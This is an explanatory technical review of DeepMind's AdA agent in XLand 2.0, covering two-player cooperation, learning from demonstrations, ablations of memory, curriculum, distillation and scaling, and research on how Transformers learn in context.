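The team tested multi-agent AdA on held-out two-player tasks, pairing it with a copy of itself that had its own memory. Scores rose with more trials on almost 90% of the tasks.

When two players have to bring two objects together and either could fetch either one, they need to coordinate. If both go for the same object, they waste time, and if both wait, nothing happens. Game theorists call this equilibrium selection, because there are several good joint plans and the players have to settle on the same one.

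In "Pass over the wall repeatedly", an opaque wall separates the players, so neither can see the other's half of the world. Two of the three starting objects are frozen in place, and the players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. AdA's reward on this task increases with the number of trials. With few trials, the two copies of AdA explore, sometimes separately and sometimes together. With more, they find a solution and then shorten it by splitting the work. The team says that training did not reward this behaviour directly, except that both players earn reward for the same goal. However, half of the training tasks had two players, so AdA had plenty of practice cooperating. During the test, it had to work out who should do what in this task.

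To measure how much a capable partner helps, Bauer and colleagues picked the 216 of their 1,000 two-player test tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules don't mention a particular player. They compared AdA playing with a copy of itself and AdA playing with a partner that acts at random. With the random partner, they tried AdA in both player positions and kept the better score. AdA did much better with its copy, both on the first trial and after several. The researchers conclude that the copies divide the labour.

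That is plausible, but other differences could contribute. Two competent players would find the right combination sooner than one, and both would earn the reward, even if they never coordinated. A random partner may also do harm by triggering a dead-end rule that destroys an object AdA needs. A partner that stood still would have been a better control, and tests with one copy exploring alone for twice as long would have helped to separate the effect of extra searching from that of division of labour.

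Playing with a copy of itself is the easiest kind of cooperation for AdA because both players have the same weights and tend to react to the same situation in compatible ways. AdA also trained with many older versions of itself. The two-player results cover a copy and a random partner, but not a person or an independently trained agent, whose habits could differ from AdA's. The human study used only single-player tasks.

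### Showing AdA the solution

In its usual tests, AdA has to find the solution itself, but the team also tried showing it one. A fine-tuned agent controlled the avatar for the first trial, while AdA received the camera images, actions and rewards as usual. AdA then played the remaining trials by itself. Its training had not included such demonstrations.

AdA's input doesn't indicate who is controlling the avatar, so the demonstration enters its memory in the same form as its own experience, like an unusually successful first trial. This may be why the method works without special training, since AdA has already learned to repeat its successes. Copying a player seen from outside would be a different task, because AdA would have to translate that player's actions into its own.

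Across the 30 single-player probe tasks, AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one at every number of trials. But its score in the second trial was lower than the demonstrator's in the first, so it didn't copy the solution perfectly. The demonstration hurt performance on only one task.

Where a demonstration helps depends largely on how much AdA has to remember:

| Kind of task | Example | Effect of the demonstration |
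|---|---|---|
| Short route to an object | "Navigation: hold up high" | AdA goes almost straight to the object |
| Long, winding route | "Navigation: find the cube" | No improvement |
| One or two rules to trigger | "Same signature: match colours" | AdA triggers the right rule at once and gets a perfect score |
| Three or more rules to trigger | "Same signature: three steps" | AdA remembers some of the rules and keeps exploring, usually scoring about the same as without help |

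Bauer and colleagues suggest that the long route doesn't fit into AdA's memory. This makes sense if the trial lasts the full 40 seconds, because the demonstration then fills the 300 steps that each layer stores directly. Once AdA starts to move, each new step replaces the oldest stored step of the demonstration. If AdA moves more slowly than the demonstrator did, it loses direct access to parts of the route before it needs them. Higher layers can still hold traces of those parts, but apparently not enough to follow a winding path.

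Some tasks don't fit this pattern. "Same signature: destroy to protect" has a short solution, but the player first has to destroy a black sphere that would otherwise destroy the goal object. After the demonstration, AdA didn't seem to remember this step, which is the least obvious one to copy because it brings no reward. "Irreversible production" takes three rules, but AdA learned it from the demonstration. The objects for its last rule are close together, which probably makes the final part easier to reproduce.

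Physical accidents also make demonstrations harder to follow. In the "Small workstation" tasks, the demonstrator moves cleanly among the objects, but AdA knocks some out of place and ends up in a situation the demonstration never covered. Subtler strategies don't carry over well either. The goal of "Antimatter" is to leave no line of sight between any black sphere and any yellow sphere. The player can do this by hiding the spheres from one another or by making pairs touch, which destroys them. AdA copied the destruction, but the team didn't see it go straight to hiding the spheres.

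In one of the "Object permanence" tasks, AdA tends to take the wrong path, but after a single demonstration it reliably takes the right one. The demonstrator in this main experiment was a fine-tuned version of AdA, so its movements were probably familiar to AdA.

The team also gave AdA a harder test, using demonstrations by expert human players on six tasks. In "Navigation: hold up high" and "Object permanence: yellow cube", AdA came close to the best possible score and did better than the human demonstrator. But human demonstrations didn't help with "Spacer tool", "Transform to transport" or "Navigation: find the cube with teaser", where the player sees the cube at the start but loses sight of it on the way. Bauer and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too different from the ones AdA trained on. They found no task on which a successful human demonstration enabled AdA to do something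 it otherwise couldn't. AdA can learn from a demonstration which path to take or which objects to combine, without having to experiment, but it doesn't seem to learn how to push one object with another.

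## Experiments that remove or enlarge one part at a time

The demonstrations tied some of AdA's failures to the length of its memory and others to situations that were rare in its training tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the DeepMind team measured how much AdA's task space, memory, curriculum, teacher and network size each contribute by changing one at a time, training a new agent and comparing it with the original.

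Training takes a lot of compute, so the team usually trained one agent per setting. To measure how much results vary by chance, they trained five copies of a small version of AdA (76 million parameters) from different random starting weights. The standard deviation between the copies was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. The team says the differences in the comparisons below are much larger than that, but they checked only the small version, and large networks may vary more.

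The settings also differ from one comparison to the next, so scores from different comparisons can't be set side by side:

| What changes | Transformer parameters | Task pool | Curriculum | Teacher | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | 76M in the whole network | 25 billion | no-op filtering | none | 50 billion |
| Teacher | 23M and 265M | one- and two-player tasks | PLR | with and without | 22 billion |
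| Network size | 6M to 265M | 25 billion | no-op filtering | shared, 23M | 75 billion |
| Memory length | 23M | 200 million | no-op filtering | shared, 23M | 25 billion |
| Trials per training episode | 23M | 200 million | no-op filtering | shared, 23M | 50 billion |
| Size of task pool | 23M and 75M | 200 million and 25 billion | no-op filtering | shared, 23M | 25 billion |
| Terrain | 6M to 75M | about 200 million | no-op filtering | a different one for each terrain | 23 billion |

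Most of these agents trained with no-op filtering, but both final versions of AdA used prioritised level replay (PLR). None of the comparisons replaces Muesli with another algorithm, so we can't tell how much Muesli's learned model contributes.

### Three kinds of memory

Bauer and colleagues compared three kinds of memory, keeping the whole network at 76 million parameters each time. One agent had a GRU, a standard recurrent network. Another had a GRU with an attention module, which stores 64 of the network's past states and looks up the relevant ones. The module saves only every eighth state, so it reaches back 512 steps, or 68 seconds. The third agent had AdA's Transformer-XL.

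The plain GRU failed to adapt. Adding attention to it closed most of the gap with the Transformer-XL, which performed best, but the GRU with attention ran more slowly than a Transformer of the same size.

The team concludes that recurrent networks can't adapt in XLand 2.0, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one run of one design. Recurrent networks did adapt in bandit problems and small mazes in 2016, so a recurrent memory can support an inner loop when there is less to remember.

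The GRU may have failed because it is harder to train than attention. It rewrites its memory at every step, so it has to learn not to overwrite a fact it will need later. If the GRU also trained on recordings of 80 steps, the outer loop could correct such overwriting only over 11 seconds at a time, whereas a useful fact may have to last for minutes. An attention module keeps exact copies of past states and has to learn only which ones to look up. If so, a GRU of the same size might have had enough room for the information.

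### Uniform sampling against the two curricula

Agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool did far worse than agents trained with either curriculum, no-op filtering or PLR, both on the first trial and after several. PLR did better than no-op filtering, particularly when the agent had many trials.

Agents trained with either curriculum also learned faster for a given number of training steps. When Bauer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead, no-op filtering was slightly ahead early in training and PLR overtook it later. No-op filtering uses more computation to choose tasks, because AdA plays each candidate ten times, while PLR needs only one evaluation. The team suggests that this extra computation finds better tasks at the start.

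Both curriculum methods selected simple tasks at first and more complex ones as the agent improved, although neither is designed to select difficult tasks. The team tracked this through properties of the selected tasks, such as the number of production rules.

The team also tested different ways for PLR to score tasks. Scoring a task by its last trial gave better results than scoring it by the first trial or by the average of all trials. Of the three error measures described earlier, the one based on predicted values did worst. The one based on action probabilities matched the simple prediction error over many trials but did worse on the first trial.

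PLR does better than no-op filtering with many trials, and Bauer and colleagues say this indicates that a "regret-based curriculum" is especially helpful for longer adaptation. But unlike no-op filtering, PLR also scores the last trial of a full episode and returns to tasks whose scores stay high. Either difference could explain its lead, whether or not its score tracks regret.

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) states that the value error PLR typically uses doesn't generally correspond to regret. For example, in a one-trial episode of "3 spheres jumbled", a perfect player has zero regret but can't predict whether its guess will succeed. Its value error therefore stays high, and PLR would keep rating the task as worth practising.

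The same work describes two scores that come closer to regret. One, the positive value loss, averages only the errors where things went better than the agent predicted. This tends to favour tasks where the agent has occasionally done well. It is still biased, because the targets for the predictions come from the agent's current policy, which may be far from the best one. The other score uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on the task:

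$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

$R_{\max}$ is that highest return, $V(s_t)$ is the value the agent predicts in state $s_t$, and $T$ is the length of the attempt. If an agent once earned 0.6 on a task but now predicts 0.2 at every step, the score is 0.4. Both alternatives work in practice, but like AdA's prediction error, neither identifies a solvable task on which the agent has never earned anything.

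*No Regrets* (2024) questions whether these estimates should be used at all. Its experiments include JaxNav, a simulated navigation problem in which an agent has to reach a goal. The paper's method, SFL, picks levels by learnability, which is $p(1-p)$ for a level the agent solves with probability $p$. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it never solves scores zero.

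The methods performed about the same on average across all levels, but SFL was more robust than the existing curricula on the hardest ones. Only a method with privileged information matched it. This method scored each level by $1-p$, the agent's failure rate, and drew only solvable levels, so its score was close to true regret. When the same score was used to choose from all levels, the method did badly because it kept selecting unsolvable ones. *No Regrets* concludes that flawed approximations of regret caused the weak results of earlier methods.

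This criticism probably does less damage to AdA's results than to their explanation. Both of AdA's curricula already favour tasks that it solves sometimes but not reliably, so in practice they may select much the same tasks as learnability does. Bauer and colleagues' comparison therefore supports choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and it leaves open whether a better measure of that edge would have produced a better agent. (Learnability shares the problem with one-trial guessing games. With $p=1/3$, "3 spheres jumbled" scores 0.22, close to the maximum, however good the player is.)

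### With and without a teacher

To test distillation, Bauer and colleagues trained a network with 23 million Transformer parameters and another with 265 million, each with and without a teacher. The agents trained for 22 billion steps on the mixture of one- and two-player tasks. Without a teacher, the large network did much worse than the small one. When both learned from a 23-million-parameter teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the large network clearly did better.

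The first result may be surprising, since a larger network can in principle represent everything a smaller one does. But the larger network still has to learn those weights, and early in training it gets very little reward to learn from.

The comparison leaves out the teacher's 22 billion steps of experience, but a second experiment counted the teacher's steps. The team trained a 23M agent from scratch, copied it after 25 billion steps, and used the copy to teach a new network of the same size. At the same total number of steps, including the teacher's, the student scored well above the original agent, which had kept training. The gain was larger at the 20th percentile than at the median.

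The student had no more parameters and no more experience than the original, so neither explains the benefit. The team speculates that a network forms bad internal representations early on, while it is still acting almost at random, and has trouble getting rid of them. A new network that starts by imitating a competent teacher skips that phase. A third generation, taught by the second, improved again, but by less.

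### Larger networks and what they cost

To compare network sizes, Bauer and colleagues trained seven agents with between 6 million and 265 million Transformer parameters. They kept six layers and changed only the width, because extra layers would also have lengthened the agent's memory. Every agent started with the same 23-million-parameter teacher and trained for 75 billion steps.

Larger networks scored higher, with the clearest gains on the hardest tasks. The team plotted the scores on axes where a straight line means that the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law:

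$$1-S = C\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $S$ is the score, $N$ is the number of Transformer parameters, and $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, each doubling of the network would cut the shortfall by about 19%. A score of 0.50 would rise to 0.59 after one doubling and 0.67 after two, with each further doubling adding less than the one before.

The lines were roughly straight, which resembles the scaling laws of language models. The team describes the evidence as covering two to three orders of magnitude, but going from 6 million to 265 million is a 44-fold increase, which is less than two orders. Over such a range, other curves could also look straight. The agents were also still learning, though more slowly.

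The lines were steeper for episodes with more trials, and the team concludes that larger networks help adaptation more than they help first attempts. That conclusion depends partly on the choice of axes. Suppose a larger network raises the 13-trial score from 0.80 to 0.90 and the one-trial score from 0.40 to 0.55. The 13-trial score's shortfall from 1 halves while the one-trial shortfall falls by a quarter, so the 13-trial line looks steeper even though the one-trial score gained more points.

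All of this compares networks after the same number of steps, and a step costs more in a larger network. The team therefore also compared the agents after the same number of arithmetic operations. Since each agent stops when the budget runs out, the small ones train for much longer:

| Transformer parameters | Steps for $2.0\times10^{20}$ operations, playing and learning | Steps for $1.0\times10^{20}$ operations, learning only |
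|---|---|---|
| 6M | 97 billion | 92 billion |
| 23M | 44 billion | 76 billion |
| 42M | 27 billion | 65 billion |
| 57M | 23 billion | 58 billion |
| 75M | 18 billion | 51 billion |
| 169M | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| 265M | 5 billion | 23 billion |

When the compute for both playing and learning was counted, scores rose with model size up to about 57M parameters and then fell. The final single-agent AdA is much larger, at 169M.

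The peak depends heavily on the budget. At 5 billion steps, the 265M network has only just finished its 4 billion steps with the teacher and has not yet learned much by itself. A larger budget would probably move the peak towards larger networks. The computation needed for playing also affects the peak. From the smallest network to the largest, the operations per step grow about 37-fold for an actor and 4-fold for the learner, and part of that difference may come from the chips' inefficiency with single steps. When only the learner's operations are counted, performance still rises with size, although less steeply than at equal steps.

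The shared teacher, which had 23M parameters and learned from the smaller task pool, also complicates the results. It may have limited the larger students or suited some sizes better than others. The team gives it as one reason the lines aren't exactly straight.

### Longer memory and more trials

Bauer and colleagues also varied how many past steps each layer of a 23M agent stores, from 100 to 700. The agent has six layers, so its effective memory ranged from 600 to 4,200 steps. Scores again rose along roughly straight lines, which were steeper when the agent had more trials. Gains were larger on the hardest tasks.

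An episode of five trials has at most 1,500 steps, so an effective memory of 1,800 steps should hold all of it. Yet scores on five-trial episodes kept rising as effective memory grew to 4,200 steps. Over that range, the period each layer can access directly grows from 40 seconds, with 300 stored steps, to 93 seconds, with 700. The team concludes that the network uses directly stored activity more easily than information that has passed through several layers. This fits the demonstration tests, where AdA couldn't follow a winding route that filled its direct memory.

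A longer memory requires more computation, mostly in the actors. Lengthening it from 600 to 4,200 steps raises an actor's operations per step about sixfold. When each agent was trained with the same total of $7.9\times10^{19}$ operations, the one with the shortest memory trained for 31 billion steps and the one with the longest for 8 billion, but longer memory still gave better scores. Lengthening the memory therefore looks like a better use of extra computation than enlarging the network, at least for an agent this small.

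Neither change takes AdA much beyond the length of the episodes it trained on. Agents that trained on one to six trials stopped improving after about 13. To raise this limit, the team varied the maximum number of training trials (6 or 24) and the effective memory (1,800 or 7,200 steps, using the method that stores only one step in four). Training on more trials had the largest effect and improved performance in late trials even when the memory stayed short. Adding memory helped only the agents that also trained on more trials. The recurrent network that summarises the skipped steps made little difference by itself.

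With both changes, agents continued to adapt in episodes lasting more than 30 minutes (48 trials of 40 seconds each). The longer memory reaches back at most 16 minutes, so by the end of such an episode the agent can no longer access the first half, directly or indirectly. It has to reuse what it learned early on to retain it.

The team takes the benefit of longer memory as evidence that AdA combines information from many trials and doesn't just react to the previous one. This inference is reasonable, because an agent that needed only the last trial would have gained little from a memory spanning 24 trials. The evidence would be stronger with a test that erased particular earlier trials from memory and measured what AdA then got wrong.

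Training on longer episodes could help by giving the agent practice at playing well with a memory full of earlier attempts. Because of the discount, an agent in its first trial has hardly any incentive to prepare for its twentieth, but it still earns reward for playing well when it gets there. An agent that never got past six trials in training would have had no such practice.

### More tasks and more varied terrain

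Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of task variety by training separate agents on the pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. At both sizes tested, 23M and 75M Transformer parameters, agents scored higher with the larger pool, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger agent gained more. The team suggests that larger networks are more prone to overfitting, which here would mean learning habits specific to the tasks in a small pool.

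The larger pool has 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games. The team changed both at once, so the result doesn't show whether AdA benefits more from new terrain or from new rules. The number of games matters more for the claim that AdA learned a general way of discovering rules. Training an agent on 4,000 worlds with 500,000 games would have separated the two effects.

Another experiment kept the games the same and changed the terrain. One set of agents trained in 4,000 different worlds. The other trained in a single empty room, with 5,000 different arrangements of the starting objects to keep the number of tasks similar. Each set was tested on its own kind of terrain. In the varied worlds, larger networks did better up to at least 75M Transformer parameters. In the empty room, scores began to fall after 42M.

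The team concludes that simple tasks can limit the benefit of larger networks. The evidence for the decline is thin because it comes from one training run of a 57M-parameter network, the only empty-room network larger than 42M. The two sets also had different teachers. The empty-room teacher came from more than six generations of agents, starting in the first version of XLand, whereas the other had trained from scratch in XLand 2.0. The team acknowledges that it therefore cannot separate the effect of the terrain from that of the teacher.

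### Evidence from smaller agents

Few groups have the compute to repeat these experiments in XLand 2.0. *XLand-MiniGrid* needs much less, since its grid worlds can run on the same graphics chips as the agent. It comes with millions of tasks and with open-source baseline agents that train at millions of steps per second. At one million steps per second, 100 billion steps would take about 28 hours, compared with four weeks for single-agent AdA. Researchers could train several agents per experimental setting instead of one. A grid world leaves out the camera image and the physical handling of objects, so it could test AdA's curriculum and memory more directly than its skill in a 3D world.

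Other researchers have studied memory on standard benchmarks for meta-RL, with agents far smaller than AdA. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, replaced the usual memory with a small neural network that keeps learning during the task. At each step, the agent turns its latest experience into a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_t$, and the memory network $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ takes a gradient step towards predicting one from the other:

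$$\mathcal{M}_t=\mathcal{M}_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\,\tfrac12\big\|f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(\mathbf{k}_t)-\mathbf{v}_t\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ stands for the weights of the memory network and $\eta_t$ for the size of the step. To recall something, the agent feeds a query into the updated network. The rest of the agent stays fixed, so the weights that change within a task are the memory itself. (This blurs the line between learning in the weights and learning in memory. In AdA, nothing runs gradient descent by design while the agent plays.)

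METTA resets this memory after every trial, but it saves a summary of each trial and uses attention to look up the relevant summaries later. Reading a few summaries takes much less computation than attending to every past step. METTA took about 2.2 milliseconds per step regardless of the history's length. TrMRL, an earlier Transformer-based agent, took 0.6 milliseconds per step with 25 steps of history and 9.2 milliseconds with 500.

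One of the tests, PointMaze, resembles the exploration problem in XLand. The agent has ten trials to find a hidden goal in a small maze, it earns reward only on reaching the goal, and the goal stays in the same place between trials. Najar and colleagues compared METTA with TrMRL and with ECET, another Transformer-based agent:

| | Share of the maze that the agent visits | Overlap between consecutive trials | Steps per trial |
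|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.45 | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 0.25 | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 0.33 | 1.00 | 373 |

An overlap of 1.00 means that TrMRL visited the same squares in every trial, even after failing. We would expect this from an agent that ignores its earlier trials and always takes the action it ranks highest, as METTA does in its tests. METTA explored more, but with an overlap of 0.79 it still revisited many of the same squares.

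These results seem to contradict Bauer and colleagues, whose best agent used a Transformer. The difference in scale probably explains most of the disagreement. The PointMaze agents had trained for only 1.5 million steps when measured, compared with billions for the AdA agents. Najar and colleagues also used the default settings for the competing methods, which may not suit this maze, so they didn't compare METTA with a Transformer trained and tuned as much as AdA.

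The team's ablations agree better with Bauer and colleagues' results. When they replaced METTA's memory network with a GRU, the agent still learned its training tasks but did worse on unseen ones. Mamba, a newer recurrent design, had the same weakness, whereas a simplified Transformer came closer to the original METTA. With five runs per setting, these results are better evidence than AdA's single comparison that the type of memory affects how well an agent generalises. They also show that poor generalisation may not be visible in an agent's training scores.

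They also switched off the memory network's updates while keeping the summaries of earlier trials. Performance dropped sharply on PointMaze but barely changed on ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks in which the agent can see the goal position and only has to recognise the kind of task. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates did much worse in its first trial and hadn't caught up after 25 trials. Fast learning within a trial therefore matters most when the agent has to discover something by acting, as it does in most of AdA's hidden-rule tasks.

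In ML10 and ML45, which train on 10 and 45 kinds of robot-arm task, METTA succeeded more than half the time on kinds of task that were absent from training. Its lead over the other methods reached about 40 percentage points. AdA's held-out tasks, by contrast, recombine familiar parts. The two results are also hard to compare because METTA's is a success rate and AdA's is reward relative to a fine-tuned agent. Hoppmann and Scholz complain of this problem across the field, where papers often illustrate their performance measures in figures and rarely define them mathematically.

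Other methods, such as VariBAD, build an explicit belief about the task. In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) trained a Transformer to infer the task from observations and rewards, without the agent's actions. They also stopped the policy's training signal from reaching the Transformer. They argue that this signal would make the belief describe what the current policy needs instead of what the task is, and that the noise of reinforcement learning would make the belief unstable. On ML10, they report faster adaptation and better generalisation than other methods that use an explicit task representation.

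Leaving out actions may be harder in XLand 2.0, where an agent has to work out whether it triggered a rule itself or two objects happened to roll together. AdA receives its previous action at every step, and the same reward signal trains both its memory and its choice of actions. What AdA has learned about a task is therefore mixed in with the activity that selects its next action.

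## Studies of the computation inside networks

Nobody seems to have published a study that looks inside AdA's network for what it has learned about a task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports scores, ablations and recordings of play, and Hoppmann and Scholz describe AdA's components without examining its activity. The evidence comes instead from small Transformers trained on artificial problems, pretrained language models, and other game-playing agents.

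These studies make claims of different strength. The weakest version of the claim that an agent solves "3 spheres jumbled" by elimination is that a network of its design could do so. A researcher can prove this by writing down weights that carry out the procedure, but training might arrive at other weights. A stronger version is that the trained network's outputs match the procedure's, but different procedures can give the same outputs. The strongest is that the network actually runs the procedure. To support it, researchers can change the network's internal activity and check that its behaviour changes accordingly. For instance, they could erase the record that the left sphere failed and see whether the agent tries it again.

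### Gradient descent by attention

Gradient descent normally changes a network's weights, but attention can do the same arithmetic on numbers in memory while the weights stay fixed. Suppose the input contains two examples of a rule, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict $y$ for $x=3$. The rule is $y=2x$, so the answer is 6.

To find the rule by gradient descent, one starts with a slope of $w=0$ and measures the error on the examples:

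$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)^2,\qquad w\;\leftarrow\; w+\eta\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)\,x_i.$$

The second formula moves $w$ in the direction that reduces the error, with step size $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the first step gives $0.1\,(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)=1.0$. The remaining errors on the two examples are 1 and 2, so the second step adds $0.1\,(1\cdot1+2\cdot2)=0.5$ and gives 1.5. A third step would give 1.75, because each step halves the distance to the true slope of 2.

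After the first step, the prediction for $x=3$ is 3.0. The same number comes out of a sum over the examples, without anyone working out the slope first:

$$\hat y=\sum_i \underbrace{(x_i\cdot 3)}_{\text{score}}\;\underbrace{0.1\,y_i}_{\text{value}}=3\cdot0.2+6\cdot0.4=3.0.$$

This is an attention sum. The query is the new input, the keys are the example inputs, and the values are the example outputs multiplied by the step size.

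A second layer can take the second step, but it needs the remaining errors instead of the original outputs. The first layer can compute these errors by treating each example's input as a query too. It predicts 1 for the first example and 2 for the second, and subtracting these predictions from the outputs leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second layer then adds $0.1\,(1\cdot3+2\cdot6)=1.5$ to the prediction, raising it to 4.5, which is three times the new slope of 1.5.

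*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave this construction for any linear rule. It requires linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights. A standard Transformer applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the example, scores of 3 and 6 would become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The output would be about 3.9, because it would be a weighted average of 2 and 4, which cannot reach 6.

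The team then trained networks on random linear rules, with ten examples of each. A trained network with a single linear attention layer made the same errors as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. Its weights also matched the construction after the team corrected for a difference in scale, and averaging the two sets of weights produced a network that performed equally well. When the team applied the trained layer repeatedly, with a damping factor, its error fell just as it does with repeated gradient steps. The network is small enough that researchers can tell what it computes from its weights, so the evidence doesn't depend on matching outputs alone.

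The match with gradient descent is looser in larger networks. Transformers with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant that also transforms the inputs described them well, but for five layers the averaged weights no longer worked. The agreement was worse with softmax attention and normalisation than with linear attention.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that Transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error. In the example, the curvature is $1^2+2^2=5$, and dividing the first sum, 10, by 5 gives the correct slope of 2 in one step. Given enough steps, both methods reach the same slope, so researchers can tell them apart only by how quickly the predictions improve. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because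 the variant that von Oswald and colleagues found also corrects for curvature.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a Transformer needs particular weights to run a particular algorithm, and that training isn't guaranteed to find weights like those in the construction because the training problem is non-convex. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear Transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if its data meet a certain condition. Recovering the true distribution of the data requires a stronger condition.

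### Learning the same procedure by predicting sequences

The networks in the 2022 experiments had practised learning from examples, much as AdA had. Language models instead train on predicting the next item in a sequence. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023) tested whether this training also produces gradient descent inside the network. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the two examples from above, because 2 follows 1 and 4 follows 2. A network that fits a slope to these pairs can predict that 8 comes next, but it first has to form the pairs, because the numbers arrive one at a time.

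The team generated sequences from simulated physical systems and trained Transformers to continue them. They then used linear probes, simple models that predict a chosen quantity from a network's activity. In the trained Transformers, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position, so the first layer had paired each item with the one before it. Probes for the next item became more accurate in deeper layers, as expected if each layer improves the fit.

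As the sequence got longer, the prediction error of a seven-layer Transformer also fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an algorithm the team had designed. The agreement is more convincing because they had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the Transformer. They called the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer because training on one objective had produced a process that optimizes another.

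The team gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples as a list of alternating inputs and outputs, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. A network that pairs neighbours in this list will also pair $y_1$ with $x_2$, which are unrelated. The networks' errors rose briefly before falling, and so did those of a least-squares fit to the same wrongly paired data. This is further evidence that the networks' procedure is related to least squares, because an unrelated procedure would be unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

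This evidence consists mostly of probes and matching outputs. In a more direct test, researchers replaced a softmax attention layer with a linear one trained to copy it. The replacement worked well for every layer except the first, provided the items had enough dimensions. This shows that these layers don't rely on softmax, but linear attention could also run procedures other than the proposed one.

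Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built the procedure into a network. Each attention layer fits a linear model to everything it has received so far. They trained language models of this kind with up to a billion parameters. These predicted text better than earlier recurrent designs but were worse than Transformers at recalling details from context. The result suggests that fitting a model in memory is useful for language, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models do this.

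### Other procedures in small Transformers

Softmax attention suits some tasks better than linear attention. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, gave one-layer Transformers 100 labelled points and asked for the class of a new one. Softmax attention can classify the new point by a vote in which nearby points count most. They proved that this vote is one step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a nonlinear transformation of the inputs. The step size depends on the context and is smaller when many points lie near the new one. Trained softmax networks did better than linear networks on hard versions of the task. The evidence that they use this vote is that their predictions resemble those of a network constructed to carry it out.

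*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences where each item depends on one of several earlier positions. How often each position matters is hidden and changes between sequences. The mirror descent in the title is a form of gradient descent suited to weights that must add up to one.

To see how it works, take two positions and two observed items. Suppose that the item one place back makes the observed items likely with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, while the item two places back gives 0.2 both times. For each observed item, the first position's share of the credit is $0.8/(0.8+0.2)=0.8$ and $0.6/(0.6+0.2)=0.75$. The total is 1.55 for the first position and 0.45 for the second. One step of mirror descent from equal weights gives

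$$\hat\lambda_1=\frac{e^{2\eta\cdot1.55}}{e^{2\eta\cdot1.55}+e^{2\eta\cdot0.45}}\approx0.68\quad\text{for }\eta=\tfrac13.$$

If all weightings were equally likely beforehand, the exact Bayesian answer is 0.67. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that a three-layer Transformer can carry out such an optimization step, whose result approximates the Bayesian prediction. They report that trained networks matched the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned probabilities. Gradient-based learning and Bayesian inference may therefore be compatible explanations, since the Bayesian account describes the best prediction and an optimization step can approximate it.

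The same kind of network can also learn quite different procedures. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They varied the number of chains in the set.

When trained on few Markov chains, the network learned to identify which one had produced the sequence and to use transition probabilities stored in its weights, but this failed on new chains. When trained on many, it learned to look up earlier occurrences of the current state and count what had followed them, which works for any chain. At intermediate numbers, it first learned to count and later switched to using the stored probabilities. Some versions of each strategy used only how often each state occurred, not their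 order.

To find out how the network did this, the team replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average over many sequences, then measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that affected the predictions formed a different circuit for each strategy. Networks restricted to slightly altered versions of these circuits kept much of their performance.

This experiment is relevant to whether AdA learns tasks or recognises them. Recall makes good predictions from a shorter sequence than counting does, so fast adaptation can be a sign of recognition. The number of training tasks determined which strategy a network used. AdA trained on 500,000 games, but nobody knows where the boundary between the two strategies would lie for a network of its size, or whether there is such a boundary in XLand.

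### When the rule changes midway

A procedure that fits all the examples in memory has trouble if the rule changes. Suppose the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which have a slope of 2, are followed by (1, 5) and (2, 10), which have a slope of 5. The best single slope for all four is 3.5, which is wrong for both rules.

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, found this kind of interference in small Transformers. The networks saw up to 20 examples of a linear function, then examples of a quadratic one, and had to continue with the quadratic. More linear examples generally led to larger errors, and more quadratic examples reduced them, with diminishing returns. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, but they made larger errors when the order of the test was reversed. Networks trained on the two in random order recovered least.

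These are behavioural results, so they don't show which procedure the networks ran. The rules of AdA's tasks never change within an episode, and training gave it no practice at discarding old evidence. It might therefore keep using a solution that had stopped working, although nobody has tested this.

### Pretrained language models

Language models can use the examples in a prompt in many ways, and the experiments on small networks don't show which ones they rely on. Rød and colleagues review several explanations. Dai and colleagues argue that GPT-style models perform something like gradient descent as they process a prompt. Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it.

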